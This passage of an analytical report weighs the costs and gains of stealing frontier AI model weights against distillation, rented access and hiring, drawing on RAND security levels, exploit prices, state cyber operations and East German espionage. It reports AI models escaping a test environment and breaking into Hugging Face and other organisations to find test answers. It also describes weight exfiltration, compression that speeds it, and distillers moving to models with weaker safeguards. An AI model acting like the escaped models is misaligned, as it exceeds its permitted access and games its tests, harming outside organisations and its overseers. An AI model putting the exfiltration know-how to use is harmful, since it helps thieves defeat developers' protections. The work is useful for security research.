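If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens at $25 per million, they would have cost about $19 million at full price.

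Not all of these exchanges became training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of those answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

### How much distillation explains

The accused companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment in June. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, however, called the September advisory groundless, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including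 American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In July Beijing had accused American companies of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

Sceptics outside China have mostly complained about the evidence. When Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, several AI experts called the charge "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July.

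Xian's dates leave out Fable 5's first release on 9 June, before it was withdrawn until 1 July. A distiller can also add a teacher model's answers late in training. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Still, five weeks is very little time, and Fable 5 can hardly explain most of what K3 can do.

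Anthropic's own account also gives the Fable charge little support. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, which appears to be Zhipu's failed attempt, and most of the Moonshot traffic it describes went to Claude Opus. OpenAI also accused Moonshot at the end of September, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

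If Anthropic's records are accurate, the evidence that large-scale distillation took place is fairly strong, but the evidence about how much it helped is much weaker. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure the improvement. Billions of tokens are a small addition to the trillions used to pre-train a large model, so the accused companies must have built most of the foundations themselves. But a small amount of good data can matter a lot in post-training. Anthropic reports significant gains in its own tests from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, though it doesn't give the size of the gains and has an interest in the answer. Distillation probably explains some of the speed at which Chinese models have caught up, but the published evidence doesn't show that it was the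 core of their development.

### Adding distillation to the calculation

Suppose distilling a model costs *D*, and the student is ready in month *m* and worth a share *s* of what the original would be worth. (Earlier, *D* stood for the harm a theft does to a rival. From here on it is the cost of distillation.) Until the free equivalent arrives in month *L*, the distiller gains *sv*(*L* − *m*) − *D*, while a thief who has a copy running from month *d* gains *v*(*L* − *d*). Theft is better by

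*D* + *v*(*m* − *d*) + (1 − *s*)*v*(*L* − *m*)

The thief saves the cost of distilling, gets the capability *m* − *d* months sooner, and then has the original rather than an imitation until month *L*. Since *W* is the gain over the best alternative, it can't exceed the combined value of these three benefits.

In the running example, suppose *D* is $20 million, *m* is 3 months and *s* is 0.7. Theft saves $20 million and gains a month worth $150 million, plus 30% of the value of the next three months, or $135 million. *W* falls from $600 million to $305 million. With a 30% chance of success, the expected gain is $91.5 million and the expected cost is still $90 million, so the theft barely breaks even.

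Even that may overstate the value of theft. To have a student model ready by month 3, the thief probably has to start distilling before it knows whether the break-in has worked. In that case the theft no longer saves the $20 million, and it loses $4.5 million on average.

| Alternative to theft | *W* | Expected profit from theft |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation, free equivalent after 6 months | $600 million | $90 million |
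| Student worth 50% from month 3 | $395 million | $28.5 million |
| Student worth 70% from month 3 | $305 million | $1.5 million |
| Student worth 90% from month 3 | $215 million | −$25.5 million |
| Student worth 70% from month 5 | $515 million | $64.5 million |
| Student worth 70% from month 3, free equivalent after 24 months | $1.115 billion | $244.5 million |

When the lag is long, a distiller is left with a lower-quality student model for most of two years, so stealing the weights pays well even though distillation is cheap.

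Distillation is also a poor substitute for an unreleased model, because outsiders can't query it. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not on general sale. In the earlier example, the developer keeps a model private for seven months and a free equivalent appears in month 11. A student model that takes three months to make after release is ready only in month 10, so distillation reduces *W* only slightly, from $1.35 billion to about $1.27 billion.

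### Why methods leak more easily than weights

A rival could also steal the methods used to make the model. RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights lists four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks: its complexity, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. Anyone who used a reasoning model could see the general idea behind it, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

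RAND identifies 44 types of attack that threaten insights, in nine categories. Most also threaten weights, and six are specific to insights. Five of those six involve former employees, staff who let something slip to a skilled questioner, or surveillance of researchers at work. RAND consulted 20 experts, who rated some attacks as feasible even for amateurs because those attacks depend on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill. The ratings are judgements rather than counts of actual leaks.

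RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker as before. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments and a programme to detect disloyal employees. At ISL4 the developer uses encryption to separate compartments and restricts its staff's travel, remote work and social media posts. At ISL5 researchers work only in isolated facilities, possibly with living quarters on site, and nobody has access to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

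These restrictions are particularly harmful to AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from different areas. RAND therefore expects security and productivity to conflict more over insights than over weights.

### When a method is worth more than a model

A stolen insight can outlast many models, because it loses its value only when others discover it or a better method replaces it. RAND thinks this can take weeks to years. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before publication could have improved every language model they trained afterwards, though the theft alone would not have given them a model to run.

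A stolen insight is worth more to a thief that does more research. Suppose an insight lets a developer do the same research for 20% less. A rival that spends $2 billion a year on research would save about $33 million a month. In the six-month example, the weights were worth about $600 million to a rival that couldn't distill the model and $300 million to one that could. The insight would have to stay secret from everyone else for 18 months to be worth $600 million to this rival, or 9 months to be worth $300 million. A rival that spends $20 billion a year would save $333 million a month and pass $600 million in under two months, although it could probably also make better use of the weights.

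A thief with few chips gains much less. Many of the known improvements save little outside large training runs, and a criminal group that never trains a model saves nothing, though it could sell the improvements to someone who does. For a company that has good engineers but can't buy enough chips, the dollar figures may understate the value, because cutting the computing power it needs by 20% has the same effect as giving it 25% more chips.

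### Hiring people and renting access

Engineers also take know-how with them legally when they change jobs. If a rival offered ten engineers ten times the $330,000 median pay mentioned earlier, it would spend $33 million a year, less than the $50 million break-in in the example. Hiring avoids the break-in's 70% chance of failure and carries little legal risk if the new employees bring only general expertise. An engineer who takes confidential files, as Linwei Ding did at Google, commits a crime. Compartmentalizing work limits what each recruit knows, so the rival may need people from several teams.

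A state can also have its own people apply for jobs at a developer. RAND considers those who are hired hard to detect, which is one reason it relies on compartments to limit what each could take.

Someone who only wants to use a model can often rent it. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers there do, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Suppose rented access costs $100 million over the six months before the free equivalent arrives, and gives 90% of the model's value from the day of release. Putting those figures into the formula in place of those for distillation gives −$110 million. A customer satisfied with rented access would be worse off with the stolen weights, even if the theft cost nothing and always worked.

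Renting is less attractive to anyone with secrets. The developer can cut off the accounts, the safeguards stay in place, and both the reseller and the developer may see the questions. Users of Chinese models have already exposed sensitive data to another developer without knowing it. According to Anthropic, a user who was probably connected to the Chinese military loaded surveillance footage of one person into what looked like Moonshot's Kimi, and Moonshot sent the request on to Claude. A DeepSeek customer exposed passwords for a Russian government database in the same way. An intelligence agency can avoid this exposure by running its own copy of a model, so its *s* for rented access may be close to zero.

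### Does guarding the weights still matter?

Guarding the weights may seem pointless if a rival can get 70% of a model's value by distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that Alibaba had found a cheaper way to close the gap than stealing servers or smuggling chips, and notes that American export controls don't cover this method. The table shows how much more a rival could expect to gain than by waiting, depending on what the developer blocks. It assumes that a rival whose break-in fails can still distil the model on time.

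| Developer blocks | Model released at once | Model held back for seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $297 million | $375 million |
| Theft only | $295 million | $85 million |
| Distillation only | $90 million | $315 million |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

If a developer releases a model immediately, blocking theft alone costs the rival less than $2 million, but blocking theft costs it $90 million if the developer has already blocked distillation. Protecting the weights is therefore worth more to a developer that also protects its outputs. If the developer holds the model back for seven months, protecting the weights costs the rival $290 million even if the developer does nothing about distillation.

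The table covers only rivals that can train a model. A small group that wants advice on making a weapon can't distil a model, so it can only steal the weights or wait for an open-weight model. Distillation by others may shorten that wait, because several of the companies accused of it publish their models. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so RAND treats protecting the weights as part of protecting insights.

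Making distillation harder also makes theft more attractive. A Just Security article says distillers currently face "near-zero expected cost" and proposes sanctions that would escalate if the companies carried on. In the example, an expected penalty of $100 million for distilling raises the expected profit from theft from $1.5 million to $31.5 million. The rival is still $70 million worse off overall, because the break-in fails 70% of the time, whereas distillation usually works. A rival that could no longer distil at all would expect to make $90 million from theft, or $180 million if less distillation also delayed the free equivalent from month 6 to month 8.

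So far, distillers who ran into an obstacle seem to have switched to the closest alternative. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly shifted to another. After failing with Fable, Zhipu's employees turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. A developer that protects its outputs well may therefore mostly be sending distillers to its competitors. For a company, going from false accounts to a break-in is a much bigger step, because it takes different skills and carries more serious criminal penalties. A government that wanted the company to succeed could supply the hackers, and outsiders might never find out.

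## What a theft costs the attacker: evidence from state cyber operations

In the running example, an attempt to steal a model costs $50 million, succeeds 30% of the time and carries an expected penalty of $40 million. Nobody has published a financial account of a real attempt, but spies and criminals have carried out many comparable break-ins. Some of the prices they pay for people and tools and some of the consequences they have faced are public.

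### People and time

In RAND's standard state operation (OC4), 100 people work for a year on a budget of at most $10 million. That is at most $100,000 a person, including equipment and other purchases, which is less than a third of the median pay of an AI researcher. If each person costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the operation costs $25 million. At that rate, ten criminals working for six months (OC3) cost $1.25 million, and 1,000 people working for three years (OC5) cost $750 million.

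States pay many of these costs whether or not they attack a particular target. RAND notes that the US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year. The infrastructure and tools this money buys can serve many operations, so one more attack costs much less than building the capability from scratch. But skilled people can work on only so many targets at once, so a state that assigns them to attack an AI developer gives up whatever they would otherwise have stolen.

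### Software flaws

Attackers can find software flaws themselves or buy them. The most expensive are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so can't repair. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collected the prices that brokers had published by early 2026. These come from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates:

| Target of the attack | Price Crowdfense offers |
|---|---|
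| iPhone, without any action by its user | $5 million to $7 million |
| Safari browser, after one click | $2.5 million to $3.5 million |
| Windows, without any action by the user | $1 million |
| Software that separates virtual machines on a server | $500,000 |
| Business firewalls and routers from major makers | $75,000 to $100,000 |

A criminal group with $1 million could buy several of the cheaper items but none for an iPhone. A state with $10 million could buy the most expensive item and have $3 million left. These are the prices Crowdfense pays the people who find the flaws, so its customers presumably pay more.

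TrendAI argues that firewall flaws are underpriced for the access they give, since attackers have used a single flaw against hundreds of victims. The price may be low because such flaws are easy to find, but the attacker still gets broad access for little money. Secrecy also raises the price. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to the software's makers so they can fix them, offers contest prizes of $50,000 to $250,000 for flaws in virtual machine software, while Crowdfense offers $500,000 for one that stays secret.

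Buying a flaw is also risky. In *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), the head of an offensive hacking company explains that customers can't inspect a flaw before paying, and that it may lose its value while still on sale. AI has increased this risk. D'Antoine calls an unknown flaw a "half-day" if AI models search the software so heavily that somebody else will probably find the flaw soon.

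A flaw costs the attacker more per use if it is repaired sooner. Suppose a flaw costs $5 million and each operation has a 5% chance of leading to its repair. By Schechter and Smith's formula, the flaw lasts for 20 operations on average and costs $250,000 per operation. If AI raises the chance of repair to 25%, the flaw lasts for four operations on average and costs $1.25 million per operation.

### Insiders

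Peter Williams, an executive in the hacking division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, stole eight components of hacking tools between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker. The Hacker News (2026) reports that he sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and that L3Harris lost an estimated $35 million. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets*, the judge ordered him to give up $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods.

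The broker therefore paid at most about a ninth of what the employer lost. An employee of an AI developer would probably want more than Williams got. Someone who earns $1 million a year and sees a 50% chance of the same sentence has an expected loss of $3.6 million in pay alone, so a bribe might have to be $5 million to $10 million. A leading state could easily pay that, but a criminal group would probably have to offer a share of the proceeds. Employees who act out of conviction or under threat would cost less.

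### Getting a very large file out

A model's answers take up very little space compared with its weights. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million users, each person receives 20 answers of 1,000 tokens a day. At about four bytes a token, the chatbot writes 80 gigabytes of text a day. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file is as large as almost three weeks of that text.

A thief can send the file out slowly to avoid creating an unusual amount of traffic, but this gives the defender more time to notice. If the defender has a 1% chance of detecting the transfer each day, a 4-day transfer has a 96% chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with 55% for 60 days and 13% for 200 days.

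Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression could cut the time needed to transfer stolen weights from months to days. Their main tests used small models, so the reduction for a frontier model is uncertain, although they found signs that larger models compress better.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking a model's outputs raises the time needed to leak a one-terabyte model through them from about one day to more than 200. In the running example, a theft is unprofitable unless the copy is working within four months, so a 200-day leak is worthless even if nobody detects it. Compressing the weights would undo part of that protection, and output checks don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

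Brown and colleagues also recommend hiding a mark in the weights so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy. The mark is cheap and fairly hard to remove but, like Banerjee's hidden trigger phrase, it is of little use against a thief who keeps the copy private.

### What state operations have cost and gained

The best-known state operations differ enormously in cost, and Stuxnet was probably the most expensive. It was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made the worm, though neither has admitted it. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant put its development cost at more than $1 billion. If that figure is right, Stuxnet cost at least as much as the ceiling for an OC5 operation. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet is also the closest precedent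 for an attack on weights that a developer keeps offline.

Russian intelligence hid malicious code in software updates that SolarWinds sent to about 18,000 customers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, estimated that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation, though Microsoft was one of the victims and had a reason to make the attackers look formidable. Even if 1,000 engineers spent a year on it at $100,000 each, the total would be $100 million, or less than $1 million for each of the roughly 110 agencies and companies that the attackers went on to exploit. An AI developer could be one of many victims in such an operation, in which case targeting it would account for only a small share of the attacker's costs.

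The two intrusions into Microsoft's email in 2023 and 2024 were probably much cheaper. A Chinese group read the mail of officials including the US commerce secretary, and a Russian group read the mail of Microsoft executives after getting in through an old test account. A US government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the Chinese intrusion. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission, in testimony titled *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, that most major intrusions have resulted from basic security lapses. A large budget therefore matters less when the defender has made a mistake that a cheap operation can exploit.

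| Operation and suspected state | Time before discovery | Yield | Public consequences for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (United States and Israel) | About three years, to 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges destroyed | Iran expanded its hacking forces and attacked American banks |
| US personnel files, held by the Office of Personnel Management, or OPM (China) | About 11 months, to April 2015 | Records of about 22 million people, with 5.6 million people's fingerprints | No sanctions |
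| SolarWinds (Russia) | At least 15 months, to December 2020 | Access to nine federal agencies and about 100 companies | Sanctions; ten diplomats expelled |
| Microsoft email, 2023 (China) | About one month | Mail of about 500 people at 22 organisations | None known |
| Microsoft email, 2023–24 (Russia) | About seven weeks | Executives' mail, and later some source code | None known |
| Salt Typhoon, against telephone companies (China) | At least one to two years, to 2024 | Call records of more than a million people, and some politicians' calls | Sanctions on a Chinese contractor |

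Four of the six intrusions lasted longer than the six-month lag in the running example. OpenAI and Anthropic together release about seven models a year, so an intruder who stayed inside one of them for a year could have stolen several models. The table can't be used to estimate how often such operations succeed, because failed attempts rarely become public and some successes may still be secret.

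The known penalties have been light compared with what the attackers gained. The American response to the OPM theft was mild partly because states usually accept that others spy on governments. Stealing a model that is a leading company's main product could provoke a stronger response, especially if the thief used it to attack others. Stuxnet's makers faced no sanctions, but Iran retaliated, which shows that official penalties can be a small part of *F*.

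### North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts

Stolen cryptocurrency has a market price, whereas information stolen through espionage is hard to value in dollars. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on or about October 29, 2026, and that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. The FBI had already blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

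The Binance theft alone was worth 8 to 16 times what North Korea allegedly spends on cyber operations in a year. The thieves will keep less than that, because they have to convert the cryptocurrency into cash while the authorities trace it. Greig reports that they spent days moving the funds through thousands of transactions, and the FBI asked the industry to block the addresses involved. But even if they keep only a fifth of the money, they will have about $1.26 billion, twice the $600 million that a stolen model is worth in the running example.

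North Korea also faces a smaller penalty than most states would. It is already under heavy sanctions, and Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* describes stolen cryptocurrency as a major source of funding for its weapons programmes. Public blame therefore adds little to *F*.

By Becker's rule, a North Korean team should steal weights only if that pays better than robbing cryptocurrency exchanges. If a team has a 5% chance of stealing enough cryptocurrency to keep $1.26 billion, its expected take is $63 million. North Korea has few chips to run a stolen model, so it might gain only $30 million a month from one, or $120 million over four months. At a 30% chance of success, the expected gain is $36 million, so the team should keep robbing exchanges. Stealing weights could become the better choice if the stolen model made the team better at robbing exchanges.

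### Breaches of AI companies

Intruders have breached several AI companies but, as far as anyone knows, have not taken a frontier model's weights. In early 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, which learned of the breach from the New York Times more than a year later.

Anthropic had two security lapses in the spring of 2026. The source code of its programming tool Claude Code leaked at the end of March. Lohn mentions that the code included a routine for sabotaging rival models trained to imitate the product, which would have been useful for a distiller to know. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that a group on the chat service Discord had gained unauthorised access to Mythos, though such access does not provide a copy of the weights.

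In the most serious known breach, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal hacking test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and accessed credentials and some internal data.

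According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. Anthropic then looked for similar incidents and found that its own models had broken into three organisations, the earliest in April. Developers presumably watch the machines that hold their weights more closely than a test environment. But a thief with a fast connection can copy a model in hours, so noticing after several days would be far too late.

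### Does AI make theft cheaper?

AI could reduce the number of skilled people an attack needs. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model did significantly better than its predecessors in multi-step simulated attacks. According to Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks and no catastrophe had followed its release.

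Attackers are already using AI models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Two of the group's members appear to have been undergraduates. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who combined about twenty AI models to break into real organisations using ordinary tools. The attacks were unsophisticated, but the models could keep trying until they found a gap, which is a problem for defenders who rely on several imperfect layers of security.

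Lohn nevertheless judged in April that the danger was "more hypothetical than realized". Martin said in September that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June without a proportionate rise in attacks. The Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence that models can attack a real company, but it doesn't show that criminals can direct them at a well-guarded target.

Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, but delays in installing repairs remain a problem. Lohn notes that some systems are hard to restart and that repairs occasionally crash computers. AI developers also hold lists of thousands of unrepaired flaws that their models have found. These lists give thieves another reason to break in and would be much easier to steal than the weights.

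Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models the contest between attackers and defenders who both invest in AI. In the model, the odds of a breach are

odds with AI = odds without AI × *h* ÷ (1 + *e*)

where *h* is how much AI strengthens the attack and *e* is how much it strengthens the defence. A 30% chance of a breach corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. If AI doubles the strength of the attack and the defender does nothing, the chance rises to 46%. If the defender's AI adds an equal amount (*e* = 1), the chance returns to 30%.

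However, attackers also use AI to get around defences. If this halves *e*, the chance of a breach rises to 36%, and the defender has to double its investment to bring that chance back to 30%. Bono finds that a defender with many systems is at a further disadvantage unless signs of an attack on one system help it detect attacks on the others. An AI developer can keep its weights on relatively few machines, which should reduce this problem.

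AI probably reduces costs most for less skilled attackers, who can now get help from it they would otherwise have to hire. A leading state already has skilled people and a stock of software flaws to exploit, and some of those flaws will now lose their value sooner. Such a state could still use AI to attack more targets with the same staff.

### Plausible ranges

The ranges in this table are judgements, with central guesses in brackets. They apply to a single attempt on a leading developer whose security is somewhat below SL3, as the reported assessments suggest. The criminal group's attempt resembles an OC3 operation, and the state's is an OC4 operation.

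| | Criminal group | Leading state |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the attempt, *c* | $0.5 million to $3 million ($1.5 million) | $10 million to $50 million ($25 million) |
| Chance of success, *p* | 5% to 20% (10%) | 30% to 60% (45%) |
| Chance of exposure, *q* | 30% to 70% (50%) | 20% to 50% (35%) |
| Penalty if exposed, *F* | $1 million to $20 million ($5 million) | $50 million to $500 million ($200 million) |
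| Gain needed to break even, (*c* + *qF*)/*p* | $4 million to $340 million ($40 million) | $33 million to $1 billion ($211 million) |

The estimate of the state's costs assumes higher pay than RAND's ceiling implies, and includes enough for a large bribe or some expensive software flaws. The state's chance of success is well below 100% even against weak security, because it has to get the whole weights file out and have it working in time. The penalty is the least certain figure, since nobody knows how the United States would respond to the theft of a frontier model.

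The criminal group is more likely to be exposed because it has to sell the weights or demand a ransom. If ten members each spent seven years in prison and valued a year of freedom at $100,000, the penalty would be equivalent to $7 million. Members in a country that doesn't extradite them would risk much less.

Under the central guesses, a leading state needs to gain $211 million to break even. If it gains $150 million a month, it needs about six weeks of use before a free equivalent appears. The criminal group needs $40 million, which is more than the $33 million a capable state could expect to spend stealing the weights itself. A criminal group that could sell only to such a state would therefore lose money on average, but it could profit if it found several buyers or a developer willing to pay a ransom.

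AI helps the attacker more by raising the chance of success than by lowering the cost of an attempt. For the state, halving the cost lowers the gain it needs from $211 million to $183 million, while raising the chance of success from 45% to 60% lowers it to $158 million. For the criminal group, halving the cost lowers the gain it needs from $40 million to $32.5 million, while doubling the chance of success lowers it to $20 million.

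## What industrial espionage has gained for those who practised it

On the central guesses above, a leading state needs to gain about $211 million from a stolen model to justify the attempt. Such figures are hard to check against experience because thieves of technology rarely publish what they gained. The best exception is East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service kept an electronic record of the technical information its informants sent home. The database survived the fall of the regime.

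### East Germany's informants

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates how much spying in the West raised East German productivity. It uses a database, described in an earlier version of the paper (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), of 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that the Stasi, the East German secret police, received between 1968 and 1989. The information came from almost 3,000 informants, many of them engineers with ordinary jobs at Western companies. Half of the informants sent no more than about four items each, while the most prolific, at the East German embassy in Washington, sent 5,344.

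Stasi evaluators described each item with keywords such as "microelectronics" or "IBM", which Glitz and Meyersson used to match items to 16 industries. About 100,000 items had to do with computers and electronics. Glitz and Meyersson then looked at what happened next to each industry's total factor productivity (TFP), the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Their equation is roughly

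change in gap = *β* × (information received ÷ output) + other factors

The gap is the log of West German TFP minus the log of East German TFP in the same industry, and the change covers the three years after the information arrived. The other factors include patents, the initial gap, and anything that affected one industry throughout or all industries in the same year. If *β* is negative, industries that received more stolen information caught up faster or fell behind more slowly.

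The 2017 version puts *β* at −0.049. An industry that received one standard deviation more information than another gained about 7 percentage points on its West German counterpart over three years.

This result would be misleading if the Stasi had concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only the information they would expect from informants already active in 1970, before the Stasi could know which industries would do well later. In another test, they used the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps after retiring or losing their jobs. Both tests gave a larger effect than the main estimate, though the differences could be due to chance. Glitz and Meyersson also checked 18 other developed countries, which never saw the Stasi's information, and found no effect in any.

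According to the 2020 article, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The equivalent figure in the 2017 version is about 6%, so the size of the effect is not very certain. Either way, the effect was modest compared with the productivity gap between the two countries. West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989, and would have been 3.1 to 3.3 times as productive without the espionage.

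In computers and electronics, the industry the Stasi spied on most, West Germany's lead over East Germany grew from a factor of 4.8 in 1972 to 5.2 in 1989. The 2017 version estimates that it would have reached 6.6 without the stolen information.

### A few good secrets, and less research

Most of the Stasi's information seems to have been nearly useless. Its evaluators graded some items and called only 2.8% of those "very valuable". These few items had by far the largest effect on productivity, while average items had almost none. But items with low grades also seemed to help, so either the evaluators or the estimates were not entirely reliable.

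The gains were also largest where East Germany's productivity was already close to the West's. A given amount of information had about 12 times as much effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap as in the quarter with the largest. Engineers who are nearly as good as their rivals can presumably make better use of what they steal.

East German industries that received more stolen information went on to apply for fewer patents, while West German patenting did not change. Meyersson, quoted in OODA Loop, describes espionage as "a way to keep up" rather than a strategy for becoming a world leader. The fall in patents suggests that East German engineers did less original work, though not necessarily less work overall, since someone who spends a year adapting a stolen design has little to patent.

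East Germany's spying was very cheap compared with what it gained. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it raised the country's industrial output in 1988 by about 7.3 billion Deutsche Mark. A former head of the foreign intelligence service put its yearly operating budget at 13.5 million Deutsche Mark plus 17.5 million East German marks, or about 17.5 million Deutsche Mark at the unofficial exchange rate. That budget probably left out salaries. The extra output in 1988 resulted from many years of spying, but twenty years of the same budget would total only 350 million Deutsche Mark.

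Some historians rate East Germany's industrial espionage less highly. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* follows one of the country's most capable spies and argues that the Stasi was better at collecting information than at making sense of it. The historian Kristie Macrakis judged the programme a failure because the Stasi's need for secrecy conflicted with the openness that research requires. Glitz and Meyersson call it a success. Both judgments can be right, since East Germany got a good return on a small budget but still had no computer industry that could compete with the West.

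### What copiers got, and how long it took

Other cases lack this kind of data, but they show how much the result depends on what the thief takes. The table includes the Tu-4 bomber, although the Soviet Union did not have to steal the American aircraft it copied.

| Copier | What it obtained | Owner's development cost | Time to a working copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Tu-4 bomber | Three intact B-29s that landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944 | About $3 billion, including production | About two years to first flight, in 1947 | More than 800 bombers, in service about five years after the B-29 |
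| Soviet Union and allies, mainframe computers | The design of IBM's System/360 | About $5 billion | Copies appeared seven or eight years after IBM announced the original | Compatible computers, a generation behind IBM's |
| Sinovel, Chinese wind turbine maker | Control software from the American company AMSC | Not public | Months | Free use of the software; conviction in 2018 |
| XTAL, Californian start-up | Source code for chip-making software from the Dutch company ASML | Not public | A few years from its founding | A competing product, then bankruptcy |
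| CXMT, Chinese memory-chip maker | Samsung's manufacturing process | 1.6 trillion won ($1.1 billion) | Seven years from its founding | Mass production |
| Chinese jet engine makers | Data on Western engines, mostly of unknown extent | Often billions of dollars per engine | Decades | Chinese engines for fighters; imported engines for the C919 airliner |

The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber, took about as long from order to first flight as the B-29 had. Copying still saved the Soviet Union time, because its factories had never made many of the B-29's parts and materials, and now had a finished aircraft to work from. Soviet engineers could not copy everything. The Tu-4 had Soviet engines and guns, and they had to adapt the design to Soviet aluminium sheet, which came in metric thicknesses.

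Sinovel got a usable product much faster because it stole finished software. In 2011 it bribed an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary for the code that controls Sinovel's turbines. Sinovel already had the turbines and had agreed to buy more than $800 million of goods and services from AMSC, so the theft let it avoid most of that bill. AMSC lost over a billion dollars in market value and cut more than half its jobs. Sinovel eventually paid about $59 million in fines and compensation, around 7% of the contracts' value. It still left the stock exchange in 2020, after years of losses and an accounting scandal.

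XTAL was less fortunate. Former employees of an ASML subsidiary had founded it, and it competed openly for one of ASML's customers, so ASML had good reason to look closely at its product. In 2019 a court awarded ASML $845 million. XTAL was bankrupt by then, and ASML took over most of its technology.

### Samsung's memory chips

CXMT is probably the most successful of the recent copiers, if South Korean prosecutors are right. They have charged ten former Samsung employees with helping CXMT to copy Samsung's 10-nanometre-class process for making memory chips. TechSpot reports that Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won on the process, and was the only company using one of that class for mass production at the time of the theft.

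One researcher copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before leaving for CXMT, according to a news report on 96.3 Jack FM's website. The notes covered equipment settings and the order of the steps. Software that monitors large file transfers would not have detected handwritten notes.

VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* reports that CXMT's materials were a 98.2% match for Samsung's, and that it also obtained technology from Samsung's rival SK hynix. Prosecutors think the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won ($3.4 billion) in revenue in 2024 alone. CXMT must have profited much less from the theft, since only part of revenue is profit and other chip makers may have taken some of Samsung's sales.

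The copy was also expensive. Wccftech's *Former Samsung Executives And Employees Charged For Leaking Billion-Dollar 10nm DRAM Tech* quotes the prosecutors as saying that a Chinese local government invested 2.6 trillion won ($1.8 billion) in CXMT. A memory-chip maker needs factories whether it invents its process or steals it, so theft saves only part of the cost of entering the business. CXMT also had to hire people who understood the notes. DIGITIMES reports that one of them, a former Samsung department head, was sentenced to seven years in prison.

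### An engineer who may have gained nothing

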